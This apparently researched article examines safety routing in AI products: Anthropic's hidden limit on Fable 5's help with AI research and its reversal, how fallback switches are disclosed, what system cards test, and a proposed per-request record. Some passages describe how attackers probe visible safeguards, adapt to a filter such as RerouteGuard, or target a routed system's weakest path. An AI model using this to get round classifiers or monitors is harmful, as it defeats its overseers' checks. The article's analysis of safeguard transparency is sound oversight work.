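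Mercor blames the new classifier for sending more harmless requests to Opus 4.8. That is the most likely explanation, since Anthropic had said the classifier would flag more routine debugging. But Mercor's comparison doesn't include how many tasks fell back before and after the change, which would test the explanation directly.

### A restriction that no label would have revealed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction on AI research. It described the restriction in the model's 319-page system card but didn't tell users when it was applying the restriction to them. If someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness in a way "not visible to the user", according to the original text quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable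 5*.

Fable itself gave the weakened answers. Some press reports described a secret switch to another model, but Anthropic's record of changes lists fallback to Opus as a revision made after launch. A label naming the model would have correctly read "Fable 5" without revealing that the answers were weakened. Anyone who tested Fable's skill at AI research in those first days could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

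A random test of 1,000 requests would probably have missed the restriction. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, which gives a 74% chance that none of the 1,000 would have been affected. Reaching the affected path 299 times by random sampling would have taken about a million requests.

The policy drew a fast and hostile reaction, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

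Anthropic reversed course within two days of the launch and apologised. Flagged requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model, and the API gives a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself to avoid speeding up rival developers that may have weaker safeguards. A spokesperson also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude shouldn't help adversaries optimise their own chips (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

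Anthropic hid the restriction because people can probe a safeguard they can see. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust, which takes time, while hidden ones can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes a spokesperson making the same point about the new version, which has to "cast a wider net" and will wrongly flag more requests.

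The argument has some force, but hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. A researcher who was wrongly given a weakened answer had no reason to report it, so nobody outside Anthropic could check that false alarms were rare.

### What users and developers can see

The companies now disclose most switches made for safety, though in different ways.

| Product | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Claude's apps | A notice of each switch, and a label naming the model that answered |
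| Claude's API | The reason for stopping, usually a category, and the model that answered |
| ChatGPT, as of September 2025 | The active model, if the user asks |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | A notice of the switch to GPT-5.2, and the model's name in the logs |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | A notice that an extra check is running, with an option to retry on Luna |

Claude's apps give ordinary users the clearest account. The API gives developers more detail, but they have to know where to look. A classifier's block and the model's own refusal produce the same stop reason, so Anthropic tells developers to distinguish them by category. The API normally inserts a marker where one model replaces another, but a later turn that goes directly to the fallback model has no marker, so software that counts only markers will undercount fallback answers.

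Asking ChatGPT which model it was using could also mislead users. The 2025 system chose a model for each message, so the model answering the question might not have been the one that wrote the previous reply.

Codex users got less information at first. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it was already rerouting some requests but still planned to add notices, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By late April 2026, the notice was part of the product, according to Vaughan. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's promise not to switch models without telling users applies only to the extra checks. Users also can't tell from the notice whether the current request or their account's recent history triggered the check.

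Disclosure in a long document reaches few users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed the separate models behind ChatGPT's router, but *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many people assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

### What system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes some results for the routed product, but for many risks it covers only the underlying model.

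| Subject | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 with classifiers and switching on |
| Skill at cyberattacks | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Ways round the cybersecurity safeguards | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Alignment | Mythos 5 in about 2,900 investigations, and Fable 5 with safeguards on in about 440, all on misuse |

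Fable 5 responded safely to 96.9% of harmful requests sent through the API and Mythos 5 to 97.1%, which is no real difference. Anthropic doesn't show how many of Fable's answers came from Opus 4.8. Fable refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but a harmless request that Opus answered presumably doesn't count as a refusal, so this figure is a poor measure of how often people get a weaker model by mistake.

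Anthropic published no cyberattack scores for Fable 5, reasoning that its classifiers would hand such work to Opus 4.8, so the two models' results would be nearly identical. On one benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, which supports the first part of that argument, but they took an average of 27 turns to do so. If Opus then continued the task, it would start from whatever progress the stronger model had made, so the combination could do better than Opus alone. Scoring the whole run would test this.

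Much of the outside testing of the safeguards was also done on a close copy of the product. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, and found no universal jailbreak. The private competition on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions. Anthropic acknowledges that the two sets of safeguards aren't identical, because each model needs its own probe.

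The smaller alignment test comes closest to giving separate results for each path. Fable handed over to Opus in more than half of the conversations, and Anthropic published how often its classifiers blocked each model. Fable seemed harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 overall. For other risks, such as undermining another company's research, Anthropic describes Fable's behaviour as "a mixture" of the two models' and assesses each model separately. Separate assessments are a reasonable starting point, but they could miss failures caused by the handover.

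OpenAI's cards mostly report on components. The GPT-5.3-Codex card gives baseline safety results for that model and separate figures for the monitor that decided which requests to reroute. The GPT-5.6 card gives separate scores for Sol, Terra and Luna and reports some attacks on Sol with its safeguards on. A customer estimating the safety of a product that uses several of these models would also need to know how many requests reach each one.

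### A minimal record

A developer could make a routed system much easier to check by keeping a short record. Suppose the office assistant runs on Fable 5.1 and the contract about an engineered virus triggers a fallback. With invented details, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version that answered | Opus 5, thinking on (the user chose Fable 5.1) |
| Reason for the switch | Biology classifier, triggered by the attached file before any output |
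| Threshold in force | Biology classifier version 12, which flags scores above 0.3 |
| Results by path | 500 forced tests on this path, 2 harmful answers; 1.5% of all requests take it |

The first three items belong with each request, and the developer would update the last whenever a model, classifier or threshold changed. Changing a threshold moves requests between paths even if every model stays the same. The same model name can also have different safeguards on different platforms. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August 2026, it updated its own apps and API first and said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow.

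Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see the scores can tell how far to change a request, and one who knows which path is weakest can target it. The risk depends on how much detail is published, since attackers who adapted to the RerouteGuard filter beat it only when they had full knowledge of how it worked.

A developer can therefore publish the classifier's version number and keep its threshold and design private. The version number gives an attacker very little help, but it would let an evaluator such as Mercor match each score to the safeguards in use at the time. Evaluators who agree to confidentiality could also see the threshold and the results for each path. A developer may reasonably keep a weak path's failure rate from the public until the weakness is fixed, but outside evaluators can confirm the fix only if they can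 send their own tests down that path.
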